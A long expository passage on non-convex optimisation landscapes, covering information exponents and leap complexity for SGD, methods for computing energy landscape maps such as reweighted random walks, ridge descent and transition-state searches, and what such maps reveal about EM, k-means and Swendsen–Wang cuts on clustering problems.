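Most targets are less extreme than the parity of a large subset, and theorists have found ways to predict how long a search will stay on its first plateau. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) studied the problem of recovering a hidden direction in d dimensions, assuming that the population loss depends only on the correlation m between the current guess and that direction. A random guess has a correlation of about 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

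The information exponent k is the order of the first derivative of the energy that is not zero at m = 0. Near a random start, the energy is therefore

E(m) ≈ E(0) − c mᵏ

for some positive constant c. When k is 2, this has the shape of a strict saddle, and when k is 3 or more, it has the shape of a degenerate one. Ben Arous and colleagues proved how many examples online SGD, which uses each example only once, needs to find the direction from a random start with positive correlation. The numbers below leave out constants and, for k of 2 or more, some further logarithmic factors.

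| Information exponent | Examples needed | In 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 10,000 |
| 2 | d log d | 92,000 |
| 3 | d² | 100 million |
| 4 | d³ | 1 trillion |

Once the correlation is clearly above zero, the rest of the search needs only on the order of d examples. So when k is 2 or more and d is large, the search uses almost all of its examples to leave the plateau.

A small change to the target can change the exponent k. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the label is f(z), where z is the input's component along the hidden direction. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a way to find k, which is to write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on) and take the lowest degree that appears, ignoring the constant term. The function z³ has exponent 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, while z³ − 3z has exponent 3. Subtracting 3z from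 the label therefore raises the number of examples needed from the order of d to the order of d².

Earlier proofs that SGD cannot beat these rates relied on statistical queries or on modified versions of the algorithm. Barzilai and Shamir proved that standard SGD needs at least d^max(k−1, 1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad range of models.

Leap complexity extends the idea to targets that depend on several unknown coordinates. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, write each input bit as +1 or −1, which turns the parity of a subset into the product of its bits. Any target is then a weighted sum of such products. If S₁, …, Sₘ are the sets of bits in the products that appear, then

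Leap = min over orderings of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product introduces, when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 1, because each product adds one new bit. The single product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 4, because it introduces all four bits at once.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about d^max(Leap−1, 1) steps, apart from logarithmic factors and rare coincidences among the weights. With 100 input bits, that is on the order of 100 steps for the first target and a million for the second. Adding x₁x₂ to the second target cuts its leap to 2 and the estimate to about 100, because the first two bits help the network find the others.

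In one experiment, a network of 300 neurons was trained on 100-bit inputs. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the successive leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in stages, with plateaus in between, as the network moved from one saddle to the next. The stages took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for a class of targets with Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that later work established the leap-2 case for standard SGD with small batches. It also quotes a matching lower bound for learning a parity of k hidden bits among n, which requires the number of statistical queries divided by τ² to be at least on the order of nᵏ. For three hidden bits among 30, nᵏ is only 27,000, so small parities are feasible to learn.

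These rates are not the best possible, even for hidden directions. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) cites a lower bound of d^max(1, k/2) for methods that use only correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs. For k = 3, the bound is d^1.5, compared with d² for online SGD. The paper's own exponent concerns the gap between the number of examples that suffice in principle and the number that efficient algorithms need.

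Transforming the labels can shorten the plateau much more. If the label is z³ − 3z without noise, it exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2. The average of the inputs whose labels exceed 2 therefore points along the hidden direction, and on the order of d examples are enough to find it. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It is 2 for even polynomials, where f(−z) = f(z), and 1 for all others. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends this exponent to targets with several hidden directions.

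Reusing data can have a similar effect. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) describes earlier work in which using each example twice in SGD implicitly transformed the labels and lowered the information exponent. Transforming the labels does not help with parity, because any function of a two-valued label only shifts and rescales it.

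## How is an energy landscape map computed?

An energy landscape map is a tree that shows how low the minima of a landscape are and how high a search must climb to get from one to another. Each leaf represents a local minimum and is drawn at the height of its energy. Two branches join at the height of the barrier between them, and their left-to-right order has no meaning. Drawing the tree takes only a few minutes once the minima and barriers are known, so nearly all the work is in finding them.

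### A map with four minima

Suppose a landscape has minima A, B, C and D, with energies 1, 2, 0 and 3. The table gives the lowest energy at which a path can cross directly from one basin into another.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| B | | 7 | 10 |
| C | | | 5 |

Pavlovskaia and colleagues build the tree by repeatedly joining the two basins with the lowest barrier between them. A and B join first, at 4. They then count as one basin, and its barrier to any other basin is the lower of A's and B's barriers to that basin, which gives 7 to C and 8 to D. C and D join next, at 5, the lowest remaining barrier. The two pairs then join at 7.

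```
7            ┌───────────┐
6            │           │
5            │        ┌──┴──┐
4         ┌──┴──┐     │     │
3         │     │     │     D
2         │     B     │
1         A           │
0                     C
```

A search stuck in A has to climb from 1 to 7 to reach the global minimum at C. The route through B is lower than the direct crossing, which is at 9.

The tree keeps three of the six barriers. With 500 minima, it would keep 499 of 124,750. Smeeton (2014) adds in *Visualizing energy landscapes* that the tree holds no information about the structure of the minima, so two neighbouring leaves may be very different solutions. Joining the lowest barriers first can also hide a real group. Hill and colleagues saw this in a landscape over small images of spots and stripes. The stripes had lower energy, and some of the spots joined the stripes' branch one by one, although they might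 have formed their own branch.

### From molecules to models

These trees come from chemical physics. Karplus and Becker (1997), in *The topology of multidimensional potential energy surfaces*, reduced all the possible shapes of a molecule to its local minima and drew the connections between these minima as a tree, which they called a disconnectivity graph. *Adding color* (2020) reports that their molecules were tetrapeptides, which are chains of four amino acids. In 1998 the chemists David Wales, Mark Miller and Tiffany Walsh drew such trees for a cluster of 38 atoms, the carbon molecule C₆₀ and a group of 20 water molecules, according to *Energy landscapes, supergraphs, and "folding funnels" in spin systems*. Topologists call much the same tree a merge tree.

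The chemists found barriers by following slopes and curvatures, which a landscape with discrete settings does not have. A standard example is the spin glass, a model magnet in which each of N spins points up or down. For each pair of spins, it is set at random whether the energy is lower when they point the same way or opposite ways. A computer can check all 34 million configurations of 25 spins, but 100 spins have about 10³⁰, which is too many to check.

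In 2001 the physicists Wang and Landau made larger systems manageable with a random walk that spends equal time at every energy level, which they described in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*. An ordinary walk spends most of its time at the few levels that dominate at its temperature. Their walk keeps a running estimate of how many configurations each level has, and visits a configuration with probability inversely proportional to the estimate for its level. Every estimate starts at 1 and is multiplied by a fixed factor whenever the walk visits that level. In a longer paper, *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, they noted that the same idea works for quantities other than energy.

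In *Random Walk over Basins of Attraction to Construct Ising Energy Landscapes*, Zhou (2011) applied the method to basins. His walk spends equal time in every basin and at every energy level, so it keeps crossing between basins, and these crossings are used to estimate the heights of the barriers. Zhou mapped the 500 lowest minima of spin glasses with 100 spins, while earlier methods could handle only about 30 spins. Pavlovskaia and colleagues then applied the method to spaces of models instead of the states of one system.

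### A walk that does not stay trapped

The algorithm divides the model space into basins and the energy range into bands of equal width. Each bin is the part of one basin that lies within one energy band. The basins are not known in advance, so the algorithm adds bins as the walk finds new minima.

At each step, the algorithm proposes a move from the current model x to a new model y. An ordinary noisy walk accepts an uphill move with probability e^(E(x) − E(y)), and can therefore take hundreds of millions of steps to cross a barrier of 20. Pavlovskaia and colleagues give each bin a weight γ, and accept the move with probability

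min(1, [Q(y, x) / Q(x, y)] × e^(E(x) − E(y)) × γ(x) / γ(y))

where γ(x) is the weight of the bin that contains x. Q(x, y) is the probability of proposing y from x, and the first ratio equals 1 if proposals are equally likely in both directions. After each step, the algorithm updates the weight of the bin that the walk is in:

log γ → log γ + η

Suppose η is 1, all weights start equal, and the only way out of a bin is a climb of 5 into an unvisited bin. At first the algorithm accepts the climb with probability e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Every step spent in the same bin, including a rejected move, multiplies that bin's weight by e, which makes the algorithm more likely to accept the climb. The probability is 14% after three steps and 100% after five.

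The step size η must then shrink, or the weights would never settle. Zhou halves it whenever the walk has visited the bins about equally often since the last halving. After twenty halvings, it has fallen from 1 to about one millionth.

The final weights estimate the relative probability mass of each bin, which is the total of e^(−E) over the bin. An ordinary walk at noise 1 visits each bin in proportion to its mass, while the reweighted walk visits it in proportion to its mass divided by its weight γ. If the reweighted walk visits all bins equally often, the weights must be proportional to the masses. Pavlovskaia and colleagues point out that simulated annealing, which heats and then cools an ordinary walk, does not visit the bins equally even at high temperature.

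The algorithm uses two kinds of proposal. One is a small random change to the current model. The other, for models with hidden variables such as the cluster labels in a Gaussian mixture, draws labels that fit the current model and then draws a new model that fits those labels. This second kind helps early on. Later, when the weights have greatly changed how likely the walk is to visit each model, the algorithm rejects most of these proposals, so it relies increasingly on small random changes.

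To find out which basin a proposal belongs to, the algorithm runs gradient descent from it and records the minimum it reaches. Each step of the walk needs a complete descent, so the method requires a lot of computation. The descent must also stay among valid models. If a descent step produces cluster weights that do not sum to one, for instance, the algorithm moves them to the nearest valid weights.

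The walk also needs limits, because a Gaussian mixture with a centre far from all the data lies on a vast plateau. In a test with 70 data points and four clusters, an unrestricted walk spent most of its time far from the data. Pavlovskaia and colleagues therefore let no centre lie much farther from the overall average of the data than the farthest data point does, and they place a similar limit on the spread of each cluster.

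### From crossings to barriers

When two successive models x and y fall in different basins, the walk has crossed a ridge. Descent from x to the first minimum and from y to the second never goes uphill, so if x and y are neighbours, the highest point on the route between the minima is the crossing from x to y. The height of this crossing is a first estimate of the barrier, and the algorithm keeps the lowest crossing it has seen for each pair of basins.

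The walk rarely crosses a ridge at its lowest point. Zhou improves the estimate with a procedure called ridge descent, which moves the two points, a and b, down along the ridge while keeping them on opposite sides. The procedure replaces a with the lowest neighbour of b that is still in a's basin, then replaces b with the lowest neighbour of a that is still in b's basin, and repeats until neither moves.

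For example, the landscape

E(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + y²

has minima at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with energy 0. The ridge between them runs along x = 0 and has height 1 + y². If the walk crosses it at y = 2, the first estimate is about 5. Ridge descent then slides the pair to y = 0, where the estimate is about 1, which is the true barrier.

In a spin glass, the neighbours of a configuration are those that differ from it in one spin. A continuous model space has no natural neighbours, and published accounts of the method differ on how to handle this. Pavlovskaia and colleagues describe ridge descent within a radius that the algorithm adjusts. The radius has to be small because the ridge may rise between two lower points. In her doctoral thesis, *Mapping Highly Nonconvex Energy Landscapes in Clustering, Grammatical and Curriculum Learning* (2014), Pavlovskaia states that ridge descent cannot be used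 in continuous spaces. She instead takes the highest point on the straight line between the two models as her estimate. This estimate is valid, but it isn't then lowered by descending the ridge, so it depends on where the walk happened to cross.

Both procedures give an upper bound on the true barrier, which is the lowest peak among all possible paths. They try only some of those paths, and every path peaks at or above the true barrier, so more searching can only lower the estimate.

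Errors of this kind can change the shape of the tree. If the walk had never crossed between B and C in the four-minimum example, the two pairs would join at 8 instead of 7. If the walk had missed B, A would also join C at 8, because the low route from A to C passes through B.

Hill and colleagues measured how loose the estimates can be. They repeated Zhou's map of a 100-spin glass and compared his barriers with those from a simple method that turns one minimum into another by flipping the spins that differ, always choosing the flip that gives the lowest energy. The simple method gave a much lower barrier in nearly all cases. Most crossings in the reweighted walk took place well above the true pass, even after ridge descent had refined them. When Hill and colleagues restricted the walk to lower energies, still well above every barrier between the 500 minima, it hardly moved between basins.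 A low pass can therefore be very hard to find, and the barrier height in a map does not by itself show how easily a noisy search would cross it.

### Mass, size and volume

The weights also show how large each basin is, and Pavlovskaia and colleagues define three measures of this. The mass of basin i is its share of the total weight:

mass(i) = Σⱼ γᵢⱼ / Σₖₗ γₖₗ

where γᵢⱼ is the weight of the bin in basin i and energy band j. This is the fraction of time that an ordinary walk at noise 1 would eventually spend in the basin. When the energy is minus the log of a posterior probability, as it is for their Gaussian mixtures, the mass is also the posterior probability that the right model lies in that basin.

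The size of a basin is the amount of model space it covers. A low-energy bin has a large mass for its size, so the calculation divides each bin's mass by e^(−u), where u is the energy of its band:

size(i) ∝ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ / e^(−uⱼ)

A basin's share of the total size is the chance that a descent from a uniformly random starting point ends there.

These two measures can differ greatly. Suppose one basin covers 1 unit of model space at energy 0, and another covers 10 units at energy 3. Their masses are in the ratio 1 to 10e⁻³, or about 1 to 0.5. A long noisy walk would spend about two-thirds of its time in the first basin, but only one gradient descent run in eleven would end there.

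Volume combines width and depth. For each energy level, the calculation takes the size of the part of the basin that lies below that level, then adds up the results over all levels:

volume(i) = Σⱼ (size of basin i below energy uⱼ) × du

where du is the width of a band. If the landscape were solid ground, this would be the amount of water that the valley could hold. In the stricter version of the definition, the count stops at the lowest barrier, where the water would spill into the next valley. A joint in the tree also has a volume. It equals the volumes of the two basins below it plus the water that they hold in common between their own barrier and the next one up.

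### Flat bottoms and false minima

Gradient descent stops when the slope is nearly zero. In a basin with a flat bottom, this happens at the edge of the flat part, so descents from different sides stop at different points. Each point looks like a new minimum, and a map that kept them all would show many leaves for a single solution. Pavlovskaia and colleagues mention this as a new difficulty in model spaces, where flat-bottomed basins are common.

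Researchers merge two minima if they are closer than a small threshold, or if the energy has no barrier along the straight line between them. For example, if the bottom of a valley is flat from −1 to 1, one descent may stop at −1 and another at 1. The energy is constant between them, so they count as one minimum. The finished tree may also leave out basins shallower than a chosen depth.

The straight-line test fails when a valley is curved. In the earlier problem of finding two numbers whose product is 4, the settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have energy 0, and a curve of settings with energy 0 joins them. Along the straight line between them, however, the energy rises to 5.06. Unless other descents stop at closely spaced points along the curve, the map will show two minima separated by a barrier that does not exist.

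### How to tell when a map is finished

As the walk continues, the list of minima can only grow and the barrier estimates can only fall. The map is finished when both stop changing. Pavlovskaia's thesis describes a procedure for checking this with two independent walks.

The two walks start from different random models, and she discards the first 1,000 steps of each. She then tests whether they cover the same region in the same proportions by comparing the variation between the walks with the variation within each. If they fail the test, both continue for another 1,000 steps. Once they pass, they run for a further fixed period, which restarts if either walk finds a new minimum. The procedure ends when there are no new minima and the total change in the barriers is below a threshold.

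As a final check, she compares the two maps. She matches each minimum in one map with the nearest unmatched minimum in the other. The distance between the maps combines the distances between matched minima, the differences between their barriers and the difference in the number of minima. In one example, the maps from two walks differed only slightly after 24,000 steps.

Two walks can agree even though both missed the same narrow basin, so their agreement does not prove that a map is complete. Zhou did a better check for 25 spins by comparing his maps with the results of trying every configuration. In 100 random spin glasses, each with between 56 and 310 minima, his algorithm found every minimum, and in all but one glass it got every barrier exactly right. It visited only about 9% of the configurations.

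He checked the trees for larger glasses using a symmetry. Reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so the two halves of a tree should be mirror images. The low-lying minima always matched, but the barriers became less reliable as the number of spins grew. The share of barriers that matched fell from 100% at 40 spins to 85% at 100, even though each of those walks ran for 500 million steps.

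Model spaces rarely allow such checks, and sometimes the walk does not converge. Pavlovskaia and colleagues tried to map the learning of simple picture templates from noisy examples. When the noise level was above 0.45 or the templates overlapped too much, there were too many minima for the algorithm to converge. Maps of grammar learning did not fully converge either.

### Searching directly for the passes

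Chemical physicists usually search for the passes directly. On a smooth landscape, the lowest pass between two basins is a transition state, a saddle from which the energy falls both ways along exactly one direction and rises along all the others. *The double-funnel energy landscape of the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster*, by Doye, Miller and Wales, shows how such a search works.

The algorithm starts at a known minimum and picks the direction in which the landscape curves up most gently. It then moves to raise the energy along that direction and lower it along all the others, until it reaches a transition state. From there it follows the steepest way down on both sides to find the two minima that the transition state connects. If the transition state connects the starting minimum to a lower one, the algorithm moves to that lower minimum. Otherwise it tries the next direction. After at most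 20 searches from one minimum, it jumps to the lowest known minimum that still has untried directions.

Doye and colleagues ran 25,403 of these searches and found 6,000 minima and 8,633 transition states. The lowest minimum lies in a narrow funnel, a group of minima from which downhill routes lead to the same place. That funnel contained 47 of the minima they found. A second funnel, whose lowest point is slightly higher, contained 446. The map shows that the second funnel is wider and has lower barriers within it, which is why the cluster almost always ends up there when it cools from a liquid-like state.

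The cluster has far more than 6,000 minima, so Doye and colleagues tested whether they had found the low-lying ones. After the first 3,000 minima, the next 3,000 changed only 13 places in the list of the 200 lowest. The converged searches also found each transition state about 2.5 times on average, which suggests that few low-lying ones were missing. They warn that transition states are harder to check than minima, and that a single new transition state can rearrange the branches.

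When both minima are known, another method places a chain of points between them, linked as if by springs, and moves the chain downhill towards a low path. Ballard and colleagues used both kinds of search on small neural networks.

Unlike a random walk, a transition-state search gives the exact height of each pass it finds. The resulting barrier is still an upper bound, since a lower pass may exist elsewhere. The search needs a smooth landscape with computable curvatures, so it does not work on discrete models. It also does not measure the basins, so chemists usually estimate their masses by treating each one as a simple bowl with the curvature at its minimum. This approximation is poor for a basin with a flat bottom.

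### Grouping minima behind low barriers

All these methods try to list minima one by one, or at least the lowest few hundred, which is hopeless for landscapes over images. To group minima that only low barriers separate, Hill and colleagues use a method called attraction-diffusion, which pulls a noisy search from one minimum towards another. The search moves on the altered landscape

E(X) / T + κ‖X − X*‖

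where X* is the target minimum, T is the temperature and κ is the strength of the pull. The temperature is low enough that the search would stay where it was without the pull. If it reaches the target, the two minima belong to the same group. If it fails to get any closer for a set number of steps, the barrier was too strong for the pull. The test runs in both directions, and one success is enough.

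The pull has the same strength at every distance, so it tilts the whole landscape evenly. In one dimension, it removes a climb if the slope never exceeds κT. The landscape in the earlier electric current example has minima at −2 and 2, and the steepest slope on the way up from −2 is 3.08. At T = 1, a pull stronger than 3.08 lets the search slide from −2 to 2 without climbing, while a much weaker pull leaves it at −2.

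The algorithm repeatedly finds a minimum from a new starting point and tests it against the lowest minimum in each existing group. It then adds the minimum to one of those groups or starts a new group. Once new groups stop appearing, the algorithm runs a second round of tests to estimate the barriers, using a pull just strong enough to succeed.

On the 100-spin glass, 5,000 rounds of attraction-diffusion produced 58 groups. The lowest members of 44 of them were among the 500 lowest minima in the map made with Zhou's method, and the two trees had nearly the same main branches. The other 14 groups were stable basins with energies too high for the list of the lowest 500. Zhou's method took 500 million steps, but each round of attraction-diffusion involves a descent and many trial walks, so the two counts are not directly comparable. The larger list had the advantage of slightly lower barriers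 overall, because it included shallow minima that paths between the deep ones can pass through.

Hill and colleagues also mapped landscapes that neural networks had learned from images. To keep the search manageable, they searched over the few input coordinates of a second network that generates images. In the map of a landscape learned from handwritten digits, each of the ten digits had at least one well-separated branch, which is good evidence that the groups are meaningful.

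The number of groups depends on κ, however, so a count describes the landscape at one chosen resolution. A strong enough pull merges everything into one group, while a very weak pull leaves every small dent separate. Hill and colleagues suggest choosing a pull that moves the search between slightly altered copies of the same minimum, but not between two minima known to be different. This works only if someone already knows two such minima.

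A more recent method finds minima in rugged landscapes without a random walk. Xu and Yeung (*Revealing more on complex energy landscapes by passing less local information*, 2026) studied how to route traffic through a network when the cost of each link is its load raised to some power. Their algorithm passes tables of costs between neighbouring points of the network until the routes stop changing. It often failed to converge when the power was below 1 and the landscape was rugged. It converged more often when each table covered only small changes to the current flow, apparently because it then stayed in one valley.

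With this method they found the greatest variety of low-energy solutions at a power of about 0.2. Between 0.2 and 1 the solutions formed clusters within clusters, and above 1 there was essentially one solution. They also drew trees of 10,000 solutions at a time, with branches joining solutions that are close together. The method computes no barriers, so these trees are not energy landscape maps and cannot show whether two similar solutions lie in one valley or on opposite sides of a high ridge.

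## What do the maps of clustering problems show?

Clustering landscapes become simpler as the clusters move apart or when a few data points are labelled. But a simpler landscape does not help every algorithm. When Pavlovskaia and colleagues recorded where searches ended on their maps, EM did well on overlapping clusters and badly on well-separated ones, while k-means did the opposite.

### Overlapping clusters

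The first test of the method used the earlier example with 70 points and two free means, a landscape small enough to check by calculating the energy at every point of a grid. The random walk found all eight minima. The two deep ones correspond to the two ways of matching the free means to their clusters, and they differ in energy because the clusters have different weights.

The main experiments used three clusters in the plane. With two free weights, six coordinates for the centres and nine numbers for the shapes of the clusters, the model space has 17 dimensions. The overlap between clusters is measured by the separability

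c = min ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ / (√n · max(σᵢ, σⱼ))

where n is the number of dimensions of the data, σ is a cluster's standard deviation and the minimum is over all pairs of clusters. In the plane, √n is 1.41, so a separability of 0.5 puts the closest two centres only 0.71 standard deviations apart. Even a learner who knew both clusters exactly would assign 36% of their points to the wrong one, if the clusters were round and equally common. At c = 1.5 the distance is 2.1 standard deviations and the error is 14%. At c = 3.5 the distance is 4.9 and the error is below 1%.

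Pavlovskaia and colleagues drew 100 points at each of these settings and mapped the landscape. At c = 0.5 the map has many minima with energies close to the global minimum's, separated by high barriers. The number of minima falls as c rises. At c = 3.5 one deep minimum dominates, and the other minima have high energies and fairly low barriers between them. Pavlovskaia shows in her thesis that the lowest basin also grows in mass and volume relative to the others. Searches should therefore be more likely to end there.

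A map of real data shows both conditions at once. The Iris data set, a standard test case, contains four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. One species stands apart and the other two overlap. In the six lowest minima, the separate species has its own cluster, which stays in the same place, while the positions of the other two clusters vary slightly. Three of the six highest minima show the trap that Chen and Xi described, with the separate species split between two clusters and the overlapping pair merged into one.

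### The effect of a few labels

In a second experiment, the learner was told which cluster some of the points came from. The experiment again used 100 points, with a separability of 1.0. The landscape was complicated without labels but had a single minimum when 90% of the points were labelled. The number of minima dropped steeply over the first ten labels and only slowly after that.

An unlabelled point adds little energy if it is near any centre, but a labelled point adds little only if it is near the centre of its own cluster. In the earlier example with two clusters at −3 and 3, an unlabelled point at 3 contributes 0.69 to the energy in either order of the centres. If the point is labelled as belonging to the second cluster, it still contributes 0.69 in the right order, but 18.69 in the swapped one. The swapped solution may remain a local minimum if most points are unlabelled, but its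 energy is now higher than that of the right one.

The early labels probably matter most because a rough position is enough to put each centre in the right basin. Ten labels give each of three clusters about three labelled points. The average of three points lies within about 0.58 standard deviations of the true centre in each direction, which is less than half the distance of 1.41 between neighbouring centres. Fifty labels would reduce the error to about 0.24, but ten already put each centre close to its own cluster.

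### Where the algorithms ended

Pavlovskaia and colleagues compared EM, k-means and Swendsen–Wang cuts, a random search that changes the labels of many points at once. They ran each algorithm 200 times on the same data and counted how often it ended in each basin.

This search first links nearby points. At each step it removes every link between points with different labels. It also removes each link between points with the same label with probability (d/M)^1.5, where d is the distance between the two points and M is the largest distance in the data. Two points at 5% of the largest distance lose their link only about 1% of the time, so close neighbours usually stay in one group. The search then gives a whole group of linked points a new label, chosen at random, with lower-energy labels more likely. This bias grows stronger as the run goes on.

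Relabelling whole groups of points lets the search escape traps that stop gradient descent. In the trap with clusters at −5, 5 and 100, two labels share the cluster at 100. The search can give all the points there the same label, which barely changes the fit, and then give the spare label to the whole group around 5, so no centre has to move gradually across the empty space in between.

With 100 points, the runs ended as follows.

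| | c = 0.5 | c = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| EM | almost always the global minimum | almost always a local minimum above the true model |
| K-means | spread over seven minima, more often the lower ones | the true model in most runs |
| Swendsen–Wang cuts | always the global minimum | always the global minimum |

Swendsen–Wang cuts did best, but comparing algorithms by number of runs favours them. To relabel one group, the algorithm must evaluate a complete mixture model for each possible label, so a single run can take as much computation as many restarts of EM.

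The results for EM are more surprising because it failed on the simpler landscape. Its failure rate there was also far above the 26% in the earlier example with three clusters on a line. But EM had to estimate only the centres in that example, whereas here it also had to estimate the weights and shapes, which gives it more ways to fail. Each published comparison uses a single sample of points, so the exact frequencies may differ for other data.

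With only ten points at c = 0.5, no algorithm did well. Runs of K-means, EM and a two-step version of EM, which starts with too many clusters and then removes some, all ended in many different minima. Ten points in the plane give 20 numbers, only slightly more than the 17 that the learner has to estimate.

### Why k-means favours separate clusters

K-means is a restricted form of hard EM and does not minimise the mixture energy. Hard EM assigns each point entirely to its most probable cluster instead of dividing it among several. K-means also assumes that all clusters are round and equally wide, so it only has to find six coordinates in this experiment.

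Hard EM adds a second term to the energy, which Pavlovskaia and colleagues write as

min over q of [ KL(q ‖ P) + H(q) ]

Here P is the probability of each possible labelling of the data under the current model, q is any other distribution over labellings, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out q is. The two parts add up to the average of −log P under q. This is smallest when q puts all its weight on the most probable labelling, so the energy of hard EM is

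E_hard(Θ) = E(Θ) − Σᵢ log maxⱼ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that point i belongs to cluster j. A point that clearly belongs to one cluster adds almost nothing. A point that could equally well belong to any of three adds log 3, or 1.10. The extra term therefore penalises models whose clusters overlap, even when the true clusters do overlap.

With unlimited data from two equally common clusters on a line, each with standard deviation 1, k-means splits the data at the midpoint and places each centre at the average of its half. If the true centres are 0.71 apart (c = 0.5), k-means puts them 1.69 apart. If they are 4.95 apart (c = 3.5), it puts them 4.96 apart, so the bias almost disappears and the simplicity of k-means becomes an advantage.

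The extra term also penalises the usual trap, where two centres share one cluster. If they share it equally, each point in it could belong to either centre, and the term adds about 0.69 per point. This makes the wrong solution less attractive relative to the right one, but K-means still has local minima of this kind, and some of its runs at c = 3.5 missed the true model.

### Learning picture templates

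The same questions arise for data with far more dimensions. Pavlovskaia and colleagues drew ten animal faces as line sketches on a grid of 9 by 9 cells, with 18 possible strokes in each cell. Each face is a list of 9 × 9 × 18 = 1,458 bits, each recording whether a stroke is present. (Pavlovskaia's thesis gives 4,374 bits because it multiplies by three, the largest number of strokes allowed in a cell.) To make an image, a computer picks one of these templates and flips each bit with a fixed probability (the noise). The learner has to recover all ten templates and their weights from the images alone.

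The experiments varied the noise from 0 to 0.55 and the number of images from 100 to 7,000, and measured the number of minima at each setting. They used coordinate descent, which changes one number at a time, instead of gradient descent because the bits and the allowed weights are discrete. The number of minima grew with the noise, but above a noise level of 0.45 the walk no longer converged.

At a noise of exactly 0.5, no method can recover the templates. Each bit of an image is then a fair coin toss, regardless of the template. Every set of templates therefore gives every image the same probability, (½)¹⁴⁵⁸, so the energy landscape is flat. More images do not help, because none contains any information about the templates.

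When the noise is just below 0.5, how much can be learned depends on the number of images. Suppose someone has already sorted the images by template, and the learner sets each bit by majority vote. With ten images of a face, about one of the 1,458 bits will be wrong at a noise of 0.1, and about 550 will be wrong at a noise of 0.45. A set of 7,000 images provides 700 for each template, which reduces the number of wrong bits at a noise of 0.45 to about 6.

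Both the paper and the thesis state that the number of minima falls "as the number of samples decreases". This is probably a slip for "increases", because they present the result as expected, and small samples produced the shallow extra minima in the example with 70 points. They also use the symbol p inconsistently. The formula defines p as the probability that a bit stays the same, but the experiments use it for the noise. This doesn't affect the landscape as long as the learner knows p, because an image with 90% of its bits flipped is as informative as one with 10% flipped.

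Without noise, they found a landscape with a single valley. This is better than the theorems on mixtures suggest, but it depends on the animals looking different. They also made 20 mouse faces by exchanging the eyes, ears, whiskers and other parts, and had the learner recover three of them at a time without noise. The number of minima rose with the overlap between the three faces, and the walk stopped converging once the overlap passed 0.5. Overlap can therefore complicate a landscape even when the data have no noise.

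Finally, they turned photographs of three kinds of animal into sketches of the same type. Three minima, separated by high barriers, each contained recognisable templates for all three animals, but with the heads tilted differently. Over 200 runs of each algorithm, Swendsen–Wang cuts always found the global minimum. K-means did worst, probably because the sketches of the three animals overlap a great deal.

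### Measuring difficulty with one number

A search that ends with slightly tilted faces has nearly succeeded, so counting only the runs that reach the true model would be too strict. Pavlovskaia and colleagues propose an error-recall curve, which gives credit for near misses. They measure the distance between the true model and the minimum that each run reaches. For every error e, the curve R(e) shows the fraction of runs that end within that distance. The difficulty of the task is then summarised by the area under the curve up to the largest tolerable error:

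area = (1/e_max) ∫₀^{e_max} R(e) de

An area near 1 means that the task is easy, and an area near 0 means that learning is practically impossible.

Suppose an algorithm reaches the true model in 60% of its runs, a minimum at distance 1 in 30% and a minimum at distance 4 in 10%. If the largest tolerable error is 5, the curve is at 0.6 from 0 to 1, at 0.9 from 1 to 4 and at 1 from 4 to 5. The area is (0.6 + 2.7 + 1)/5 = 0.86. This equals one minus the ratio of the average error to the largest tolerable error, where any larger error counts as that maximum.

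Two algorithms that behave differently can have the same area. A second algorithm that always ends at distance 0.7 also has an area of 0.86, although it never finds the true model. If the tolerance is reduced to 1, the area becomes 0.6 for the first algorithm and 0.3 for the second. You also can't tell from a low area whether the runs ended in many different minima or all in the same wrong one.

The area depends on the algorithm as well as the landscape, so at c = 3.5, EM and k-means would get different scores on the same map. Using the measure also requires knowing the true model, so it suits experiments with artificial data better than practical problems.

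### Maps of k-means itself

The chemists Luke Dicks and David Wales mapped the energy that k-means does minimise, which is the sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centres:

J(μ) = Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²

Dicks and Wales made their first maps of clustering problems from the Iris data, in *Elucidating the solution structure of the K-means cost function* (2022). These maps had a funnelled structure for any number of clusters. In *Evolution of K-means solution landscapes with the addition of dataset outliers* (2023), they studied what happens when a few points lie far from all the others.

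Dicks and Wales ran k-means from a million random starting positions, instead of using a random walk, and kept the distinct minima. The usual search for passes does not work here because the landscape is not smooth. As long as every point keeps the same nearest centre, J is a simple bowl. Where a point switches to another centre, two bowls meet at a sharp ridge. Dicks and Wales searched for the lowest point along this ridge and treated it as the pass.

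For example, three data points at 0, 2 and 4 can form two clusters in two equally good ways, each with energy 2. The middle point can be grouped with the point at 4, which puts the centres at 0 and 3, or with the point at 0, which puts them at 1 and 4. The ridge consists of all positions of the centres that leave the middle point equally far from both. The energy on the ridge is lowest, at 2.67, when the centres are at 0.67 and 3.33, so the search has to climb only 0.67 to move the middle point from one cluster to the other.

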